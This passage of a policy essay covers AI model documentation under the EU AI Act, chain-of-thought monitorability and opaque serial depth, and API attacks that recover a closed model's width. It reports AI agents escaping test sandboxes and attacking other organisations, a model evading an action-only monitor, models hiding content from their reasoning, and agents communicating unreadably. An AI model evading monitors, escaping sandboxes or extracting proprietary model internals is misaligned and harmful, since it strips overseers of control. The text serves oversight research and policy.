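| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60,000 H100-days | Chips ran at 123% of their 16-bit peak | The developer left out some chips, trained on fewer tokens, or used faster 8-bit arithmetic (which would still imply a remarkable 61%) |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 400,000 H100-days | Chips ran at 18% of their peak | Restarts, poor efficiency, or a training stage missing from the FLOP figure |
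| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Only 28 billion parameters did work on each token | The model is a mixture of experts and the architecture field is wrong, or the FLOP figure is |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nearly twice the expected compute | A second pass over the data, or a large RL stage |

Several of these explanations are innocent, but a mismatch still gives an official a specific question to ask the developer. The method can't detect invented numbers that are consistent with each other, and a developer planning to deceive the AI Office would presumably check the multiplication before submitting them.

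The energy field is harder to fake because an electricity supplier or data centre operator has its own records. At 700 watts each, the H100s in this run would use about 3,100 megawatt-hours, or perhaps 5,000 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. Oddly, the form gives national authorities the energy use to two significant figures but the compute only to an order of magnitude. An official who knew the type of chip could use the energy to estimate the compute to within a factor of about two.

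National authorities can check very little from a parameter range and a rounded token count alone. For example, 50 to 100 billion parameters and a token count rounded to 2 × 10¹³ are compatible with any training compute between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold for systemic risk.

### Reinforcement learning and the 10²⁵ threshold

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. According to a recital in the act, the total covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so RL clearly counts too.

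Including RL doesn't change the example model's compute total at two significant figures. During RL, the model generates each token, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and then trains on it, which takes about 6 more. With 70 billion parameters and five billion tokens, RL takes 8 × 70 billion × 5 billion, or 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 0.04% of the compute used for pretraining.

Newer models can use much more RL. Redwood Research guessed that OpenAI might have used ten trillion RL tokens for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The same amount would add 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the example model and bring its total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. A developer that counted only pretraining would report 6.3 × 10²⁴ and avoid the strictest duties. This model would cross the threshold at about 6.6 trillion RL tokens, or 1.3 billion episodes of 5,000 tokens each.

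Chip time might reveal the omission. Ten trillion RL tokens would take another 164,000 H100-days at 40% efficiency, and probably more, because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. But the developer can choose which period its training time covers, as long as it describes that period. The AI Office should therefore request separate chip-day figures for pretraining and post-training.

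### Additional duties for the most capable models

Developers of models above the threshold must also follow the code's Safety and Security chapter or show that they comply another way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must submit a Model Report to the AI Office before release and update it as the risks change. The report describes, at a high level, the model's architecture and how the developer built it, including the training method, and how these differ from the developer's other models. It also sets out the principles the developer wants the model to follow.

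Developers must also report changes that affect the wider risk landscape. The chapter's examples include new architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and chains of thought that are harder for people to read. Separately, developers keep a detailed description of the architecture in case the AI Office requests it.

So officials receive some design information about these models without having to ask, early enough to question it before customers start using them. The required comparison with older models is especially useful. If a company reports that its new model has the same architecture as the last one but that its preference models are now given the reasoning, an official knows what to ask about. The weakness is that the developer decides how much detail "high-level" requires. The public gets even less information, since developers need to publish only summaries,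 and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office may request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require changes that reduce risk, and in serious cases have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request, so a false entry in the form becomes much riskier once the AI Office has requested the form. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

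The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, ahead of its formal powers. The Office intends to continue these talks and perhaps intensify them. They may well cover architecture and rewards, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the subjects included how developers protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande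 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not mention architecture, training methods or rewards.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Uuk's newsletter cites a report that the Commission had requested further details, including about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Of the publicly known requests, this one comes closest to asking about the training choices behind a model. An honest answer would probably have to cover architecture and what the graders saw.

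Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The documentation duties have not yet led to a fine or formal finding.

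The act's research exemption may complicate any investigation, because both companies' agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such cases. Stanciuc reports the opposing argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The outcome also matters for design records, because developers make nearly all their training decisions before a model goes on the market.

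Staffing may be just as important. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which considers the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its call for more staff is unsurprising. Still, checking the accuracy of a developer's description of its rewards requires people who have worked on reinforcement learning, and they are expensive to hire.

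### California, New York and China

Other governments require much less information about design, or require it in much vaguer terms.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers must disclose about design | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Architecture, size, training stages, objectives and reasons | AI Office, on request |
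| EU safety chapter | Same dates; most capable models only | Architecture and training method, compared with earlier models | AI Office, before release |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing specific | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing specific | The public and a state office |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Type of algorithm when filing; how it works, if inspectors ask | Regulators |

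California's SB 53 focuses on managing catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that lists the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and summarizes their risk assessments. A developer could comply without revealing whether its model is dense or a mixture of experts, or whether it was trained with RL.

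The law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP expressly includes the compute used for fine-tuning and RL, so a developer can't stay below it by counting only pretraining. The EU's act is less clear on this point.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Both laws regulate how a company manages risk but let the company choose its models' architecture and rewards.

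China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require providers to take effective steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data and optimise models. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and give inspectors technical help. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

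Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The filing includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. In principle, an inspector in China could therefore ask the developer of the example model exactly what its graders rewarded. But the measures don't specify how detailed the answer must be, and the national standard for security assessments concentrates on training data and a model's answers to banks of test questions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether inspectors often ask about rewards.

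### Reasons to keep design information confidential

Companies' main argument against disclosure is that a competitor could save months by learning which rewards worked and which experiments failed. This is a fair point, since other groups were training smaller models with the same kind of rewards within weeks of DeepSeek describing how it had trained R1. A company that had paid for the failed experiments as well as the successful one would understandably hesitate to publish the result.

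Security is a better argument for limiting how many people hold the information than for withholding it altogether. The act requires officials to protect what they receive, but an office that stored detailed architectures from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. The rule that the AI Office must request each item reduces this risk, because the office doesn't hold information it hasn't requested.

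The statement that the example model learned to refuse at only one stage of training could also help a customer with fine-tuning access plan how to remove its refusals. The risk of misuse is small here, because anyone who tried fine-tuning the model would soon discover the same thing. Honest customers also need the warning.

### Reasons to publish

Companies also have motives for secrecy unrelated to competition. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) compare the people who design decision-making algorithms to agents acting for the public. An agent whose interests differ from the public's may use secrecy to hide poor or self-serving choices, and outsiders can't easily tell this from protecting a genuine trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that companies shouldn't decide for themselves what to disclose, and they think regulators can ordinarily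 require companies to disclose key design parameters without harming innovation.

They suggest using a system's errors to decide when to demand more of a company. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects far more women than men, for example, the company would have to justify its design or reveal more of it. Their framework covers generative models, but it works best for systems that make one kind of decision repeatedly. Nobody can tabulate errors this way for everything a chat model does, and a fault in its rewards may not show up as a difference between groups. Their more general point applies to the example model even without a table of errors. The fact that a grader saw the chain of thought in 24,000 episodes is embarrassing but would be nearly useless to a competitor.

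Publication also brings in more readers. Redwood Research could criticise Anthropic's training errors only because Anthropic had disclosed them, and it did so without waiting for a regulator to take an interest. Competitors who copied DeepSeek's rewards tested whether the method worked on other models, which helps anyone deciding how far to trust the original claims.

### Giving different readers different amounts

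Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing, because the public, the people affected by a system and the developer's competitors would use the same information for different purposes, and the law can weigh the benefits and risks separately for each group. The EU's form is tiered in this way. The Commission's draft rules of procedure contain a related idea. Companies under investigation would see the case file only through outside advisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

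Tiers work well for numbers. The AI Office needs the exact parameter count for its calculations, while a range is enough for a hospital deciding what kind of model it is buying. Tiers work less well for explanations, because the form treats everything about training as equally sensitive. It withholds from customers the composition of the RL tasks, which would be valuable to a competitor, but also the stage at which the model learned to refuse, which customers need to know. It would be better to sort the information by how much harm disclosing it could do. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of their documentation, and the entries on what graders could see would be a good place to start.

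California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they must publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This is useful because readers at least know that something is missing. The EU could have developers add a similar note to public model cards and deposit a hash of the completed form at launch. The code requires protection only against "unintended alterations", so the hash would let the AI Office confirm later that it was reading the original version.

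Developers could also publish many of the numbers after a delay. A competitor gains little from learning the width and token count of a model that its developer replaced two years ago, but researchers could still use them to check old claims.

Tiered disclosure also depends on someone comparing what each group was told. Suppose a developer reports in the form that a check scored the chain of thought in 2.4% of episodes, while its public model card still states that no grader ever saw it. An official who read both could press the developer to correct the card, but the confidentiality rules might prevent the official from telling customers in the meantime. If the AI Office never requests the training entry, no official will notice the contradiction.

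## Reporting design choices that affect whether a model's reasoning can be read

The EU's form lists the example model as a dense transformer, but developers can build dense transformers that do long reasoning without writing any of it down. If a model doesn't need a chain of thought, keeping graders away from the chain of thought does little to keep the model's reasoning readable.

### Why a transformer writes out long reasoning

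In the example model, attention lets layer 40 use what layer 39 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 60 computed for them. A result from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes a token, which the software then feeds back in as input.

The model therefore has 80 layers for step-by-step work before it must write something. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, which is enough for many tasks. Parallel computation helps little in predicting the output of a 500-line program in which every line changes a value that the next line uses, so the model would probably have to write down values along the way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain the theory in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only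 problems that suit shallow, highly parallel circuits. Writing out intermediate steps lets it solve problems beyond these.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this as a fragile opportunity for safety, because people can read the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI later dismissed both lead authors, in the dispute described earlier. Another author, Jakub Pachocki, is OpenAI's chief scientist.

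### Architectures that reason without words

A looped transformer sends the output of its layers back through them several times before writing a token. Other designs reason without writing tokens. Meta's experimental COCONUT, for example, feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input, so each "thought" is a list of numbers instead of a word.

Developers have good reason to try letting a model reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because the lists can carry far more information. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a list of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 131,000. But people can't yet reliably read these lists the way they read words.

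### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* as a measure of how a model's design affects whether its reasoning can be read.

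To calculate a model's depth, researchers treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. They mark the points a person could read and find the longest path between them. For example, a tiny network might have one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs (two rounds) and applies the function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, so it takes 3. The network's depth is therefore at most 9.

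Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size:

depth = min over circuits C of (max over unreadable paths P in C of length(P))

The size limit excludes circuits that are shallow only because they store the answer to every possible input in a giant table. Nobody can search every remaining circuit, so researchers calculate an upper bound on depth from one circuit that works. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also published software that does the calculation in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher.

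Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adapted the measure at Redwood Research. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds, because each round halves the number left. If the example model can handle texts of up to 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, its depth is 80 × (52 + 16 + 17), or 6,800. Writing a longer chain of thought doesn't increase this depth, because the count starts again at every token.

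If the developer built a variant that ran all 80 layers 1,000 times between written tokens, its depth would be 6.8 million. The variant could do as much sequential work between two tokens as the original does while writing 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words.

| Version of the example model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Original | 6,800 |
| Loops twice per token | 13,600 |
| Loops 1,000 times per token | 6.8 million |
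| Feeds back 5,000 internal states instead of writing 5,000 tokens | 34 million |
| Stores internal states in a permanent memory and builds on them later | No fixed limit |

Redwood says that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The variant with 1,000 loops is 400 times as deep as the open-model maximum. It would cost about 1,000 times as much to run per token, so a developer would probably choose far fewer loops. With two loops, the model would still be within the range of existing open models, although Redwood notes that doubling depth equals years of ordinary growth.

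### What depth leaves out

Depth measures what an architecture makes possible, so readers cannot infer from it whether a particular model, deep or shallow, will write out the important parts of its reasoning.

Someone also has to decide which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given step, or considering what training optimised that step to do. Under Redwood's more mechanical rule, text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and if nobody has since added new symbols to the vocabulary or altered the model to use the tokens as another kind of data. The rule also requires that training doesn't adjust the tokens as if they were continuous internal states.

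A company can therefore calculate the depth before spending anything on training, but ordinary post-training doesn't change the figure. The example model's depth would be 6,800 whether its graders had seen the reasoning in none of the million episodes or in all of them, and even if RL had turned the reasoning into gibberish. A shallow model could also learn bad habits from a deep teacher, so Redwood wants companies to say when they use one.

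Redwood finds unusually high depth per layer in two open Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It considers Kimi-K3's figure somewhat concerning, but attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to a flaw in the definition of depth, which counts long sequences of very small calculations. Redwood's figures also aren't interchangeable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Its approximation gives about 2,000 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half their bound.

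Multiplying a model's layers by its loops can also underestimate how many sequential steps of computation it can do without writing them down. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that loops up to ten times per token but saves memory by keeping only five slots for its intermediate results. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot, so the next token's first loop reads a result from the sixth. Unwritten results can then pass from token to token, and the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text, even if the tokens themselves are filler.

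Groups of AI agents cause a similar problem. Agents that exchange parts of their internal memory may be able to communicate in ways people can't read while adding little to the measured depth.

### Redwood's proposal for regular reports

In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* called on companies to report regularly on design choices that affect whether a model's reasoning can be read, and to let outsiders verify the reports. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. If prototypes were left out, the public would learn about a new architecture only after a company had built a product on it.

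| Subject | Published | Seen only by the outside verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Approximate depth of the deepest model in substantial use and of typical ones; the method of calculation | Interviews with employees; reports from whistleblowers |
| Communication between agents | Whether agents exchange or store internal states | Any confidential detail needed to confirm this |
| Monitorability | The company's view of how it varies with architecture and training, with evidence; the verifier's findings | Full test results, including parts removed from the public version |
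| Policy | Which architectures the company considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability | No separate material proposed |

Redwood also wants companies to indicate roughly how much of their research goes into the risky architectures. It suggests reviewing the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new design greatly increases depth.

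A verifier could interview engineers instead of inspecting the architecture. Interviews are weaker evidence than code, but many engineers would know whether a model loops, so a company that lied would need all of them to keep quiet. Some companies have already given METR private assurances about architecture.

Competitors would learn little from the published number, because different architectures can have almost the same depth. A model with 84 layers of width 4,096 would have a depth of 6,804, almost the same as the example model's. Redwood also suggests stating depth only as a multiple of an open model's depth. The example model copies the architecture of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so its developer could use Llama 3 as the reference and report "about one". For the looping variant, the developer would have to report "about 1,000".

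### Measuring whether the reasoning is readable

Depth can't replace tests of the chain of thought itself. Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They asked developers to give outside experts access to raw reasoning and to publish four indicators. Davies and Bearman (2026) updated the paper in November, adding architecture specifications to the access requirement and counting access to both as a fifth indicator. They audited the latest system cards and published research of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

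| Indicator | How a developer would measure it | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | A language model, calibrated against human ratings, scores the reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial at all three; only Google DeepMind reports it in this form |
| Faithfulness | Several tests of whether the text reflects the computation, before and after post-training | Partial at all three |
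| Detection | The share of harmful actions that a monitor misses in standard scenarios | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | The difference between a monitor that sees only actions and one that also reads the reasoning | Full at all three |
| Outside access and architecture | Raw reasoning, and architecture details that qualified outsiders can check | Partial at all three |

Faithfulness needs several tests because a model's reasoning can mislead in different ways. A tester can add a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether it appears in the reasoning. If it doesn't, the model may have produced the reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached. Altering or deleting the reasoning shows whether the model depends on it. If rewording the reasoning makes the model perform worse, the exact words may have carried hidden information.

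A monitor reading the example model's reasoning caught 61% of planted cheats at the final checkpoint. If a monitor that saw only the edited files caught 45%, the uplift from reading the reasoning would be 16 percentage points. Uplift can fall because the reasoning has become less useful or because the other monitor has improved, so a company should publish both detection rates.

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, because at least one company has reported each one. That is somewhat generous, since the companies earned only partial marks on four of the five. All three companies also received identical marks, although they use different tests and definitions, so a reader can't use the audit to tell whose models are easiest to monitor.

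The paper scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on informativeness, readiness of measurement methods, verifiability by outsiders, and how easily and willingly companies would report them. Training pressure on the chain of thought scored 5 for informativeness but 1 for verifiability, and was left off the final list. The five chosen indicators mostly describe symptoms, while reporting the grading choices that may have caused them remains optional. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed grading accidents, so companies can evidently report on this pressure when they want to.

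### What developers say they will do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) publishing standard monitorability tests and using the results to guide choices of architecture, data and algorithms. All else equal, it says, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". They should also prefer architectures that need chains of thought for long reasoning, until other methods offer similar insight.

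The forum does not recommend publishing the raw reasoning, because companies might then feel pressure to tidy it up. It also allows other considerations to override its advice. Further research might, for example, support grading the individual steps of a model's reasoning for safety, even if this reduces monitorability. A developer could therefore follow the brief and still train on the chain of thought or build a looped model.

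Since then, Anthropic has qualified its promise not to shape its models' reasoning, and OpenAI has begun scanning its training runs for graders that saw the models' reasoning. The companies have said less about architecture. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would "generally seek" to give outside evaluators architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that it warns of leaks.

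OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, tested the forum's preferences. In the system card, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Press reports attributed this to a looped architecture, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Redwood considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki warned against a race into unmonitorability. Because OpenAI disclosed the decrease, outsiders could criticise its decision to release the model anyway, but they couldn't determine how far the architecture was responsible.

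### Restricting architectures or requiring results

Critics of such designs disagree about what companies should promise. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a LessWrong discussion, covers most of the arguments. (Neuralese is reasoning in internal states instead of words.)

The opening post proposes a commitment based on outcomes. Companies would use a model internally only if it failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected by a monitor, even after testers had tried hard to draw out that ability. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including tools that interpret internal states. The best argument for this approach is that it tests for the danger itself, whether looping, careless grading or ordinary improvements in capability helped the model hide sabotage. A company whose model failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo the change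 responsible. If someone learned to read internal states well, companies could use looped models safely, which a ban on the architecture would prevent.

One reply in favour of a commitment on architecture is that companies can apply it before training. Once a team has spent months on a model, everyone involved has a reason to argue that the test was unfair or that the new monitoring is good enough. Pretraining even the modest example model costs nearly $9 million in chip time. Its safety committee could reject a 1,000-loop design in a meeting before training, but would find it much harder to reject the finished model. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include, whereas people reading a chain of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for.

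The opening post's author replies that it is easier to get a design dropped once there is clear evidence against it. But that evidence might arrive late. Suppose ordinary and looped models can both start out silently solving problems that take a human up to six minutes, and that this limit doubles with each generation of ordinary models but triples with each generation of looped ones. After one generation the limits are 12 and 18 minutes, a difference a company could easily dismiss. After three they are 48 and 162 minutes, and by then the company may have built everything around the looped design.

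Both commitments depend on definitions that a company could exploit. Testers can disagree about how hard to push a model, and a cap on depth would need rules for cases like DeepSeek's. But engineers can at least calculate depth in advance. Davies and Bearman describe a compromise suggested by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. Developers would preserve transparent architectures through commitments or regulation, and anyone who departed from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not suffered. It seems right to put the burden of proof on the company that wants the change, since it has the model and the test results.

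### Models that need fewer written steps

Findings from late 2026 weaken the case for relying on an architectural commitment alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on companies' unreleased models. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

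凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

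In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test ran without the company's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. If monitors that see only actions are becoming less effective, companies have more reason to keep models' reasoning readable.

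The jump from six minutes to 40 doesn't show whether architecture is the cause, because Astra may have a new one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes separately. It found that some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps, but so did lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that every developer tries to reduce in pretraining. RL and training on other models' outputs could also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. The company has some interest in pointing to causes other than architecture, given the criticism of Astra, but the finding on perplexity is plausible because a better-trained model can do more with the same 80 layers.

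A developer could therefore keep a promise never to build a looped model and still end up with a model that hides sabotage well. An outcome commitment would cover this case, but companies may refuse to make one. If ordinary progress in pretraining erodes monitorability, the commitment would limit how capable their models can be unless monitoring improves just as quickly.

Publishing depth alongside the results of silent-reasoning tests would help outsiders tell whether an improvement came from training or architecture. If the example model's successor solved much harder problems without writing but still had a depth of 6,800, outsiders would look to its training for an explanation. If its depth had also risen tenfold, they would have good reason to ask about the architecture. Redwood also suggests comparing the gain in silent reasoning with the gain in overall ability. A new design that improved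 silent reasoning far more than expected from past trends deserves scrutiny, even if the company won't say how it works.

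## Testing claims about architecture and origin from outside

The public training section for the example model lists 80 layers and a width of 8,192. It also says that the developer neither derived the model from another one nor trained it on another model's outputs. A reader might doubt this, because Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has the same dimensions, and fine-tuning Llama 3 under a new name would cost far less than the nearly $9 million spent on pretraining. Outsiders can test some of these claims without the developer's help. They can test more if they can download the weights than if they have only query access, which lets them send the model prompts.

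### Why a model's scores reveal its width

After the last layer, the example model holds a hidden vector h, a list of 8,192 numbers. It multiplies h by a fixed table of weights W, which has one row for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, to give every token a score:

scores = W × h

The result is a list of 128,000 scores, but only 8,192 numbers went into it, so the scores can't vary freely.

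Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt that produces the hidden vector (a, b) gets the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who saw only the scores for a few prompts could notice that two scores always determine the other two, and conclude that the width is 2.

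For a real model, an outsider puts the score lists from many prompts side by side in a table. The table's rank, meaning the number of lists that aren't combinations of the others, can't exceed the width. With the example model, the rank would normally rise by one with each new prompt until it reached 8,192, then stop. Rounding errors make this limit a little less exact, so researchers calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop after the 8,192nd.

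Companies sell access through an API, an interface for other people's software, and no API returns the full list of scores. Some return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. A log-probability is the score minus a constant, which is the same for every token in a list, so subtracting the list's average from each entry removes the constant. Researchers reached the unlikely tokens through "logit bias", a setting that lets customers raise the scores of tokens they choose. If the API shows five tokens, they can raise four at a time into the top five, compare them with a fifth that appears every time, and subtract the amount they added.

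They also need scores for only slightly more than 8,192 of the 128,000 tokens, on slightly more than 8,192 prompts. Using 9,000 of each requires 81 million scores, or about 20 million queries at four scores per query.

### The widths researchers recovered in 2024

Two groups published this method in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on five OpenAI models, carried out with the company's permission. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports a test on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

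| Model | Width recovered | True width | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (open weights) | 8,192, give or take 2 | 8,192 | – |
| GPT-2 Small (open weights) | 757 | 768 | – |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | Confirmed by OpenAI | $1 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | Confirmed by OpenAI | $2 |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | Confirmed by OpenAI | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | Confirmed by OpenAI | $200 |
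| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | Confirmed by OpenAI | $800 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 4,600 to 4,650; best guess 4,096 | Not public | Under $1,000 |

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 Small's outputs to estimate that its hidden dimension is 757. The model has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757, so the difference is not really an error. For less than $20, they also recovered the entire final-layer weight matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

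The figure in the last row is less certain. Finlayson and colleagues chose 4,096 because corrupted answers can only make a model look wider, and because developers usually pick widths that are powers of two, although babbage-002 is an exception. They also guessed that the model used about seven billion parameters per token, since most known models of that width do.

Width alone doesn't determine a model's size, but it can contradict other claims about the model. If the example model had a width of 4,096, 80 dense layers would hold about 16 billion parameters, so a claim of 70 billion would be false. A width that matches those claims is weaker evidence, because a developer can fake extra width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise.

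### How providers closed the gap

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after hearing about the attack. Combining log-probabilities with logit bias had made the attack about ten times cheaper. Without log-probabilities, the best method needs 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, or about 300 million queries for the example model. Without logit bias, the 2024 papers give no way to recover the full list.

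Log-probabilities have since become scarce at the leading companies. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that OpenAI returned up to 20 per token for GPT-4.1, none for GPT-5, and at most five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and then only in some configurations. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found them at 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Many models sold there have open weights, so their width is already public.

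Companies had a legitimate reason to restrict access to log-probabilities, because they also help people copy a model or reconstruct hidden prompts. But the restriction removed the only inexpensive and exact way for outsiders to check a closed model's architecture.

### Estimating size from speed, price and knowledge

Outsiders can only estimate the size of closed models. The research group Epoch AI bases its estimates on how fast a model generates text and what it costs. To produce each token, the chips have to read every weight the model uses for that token from memory, so a larger model is slower or needs more chips.

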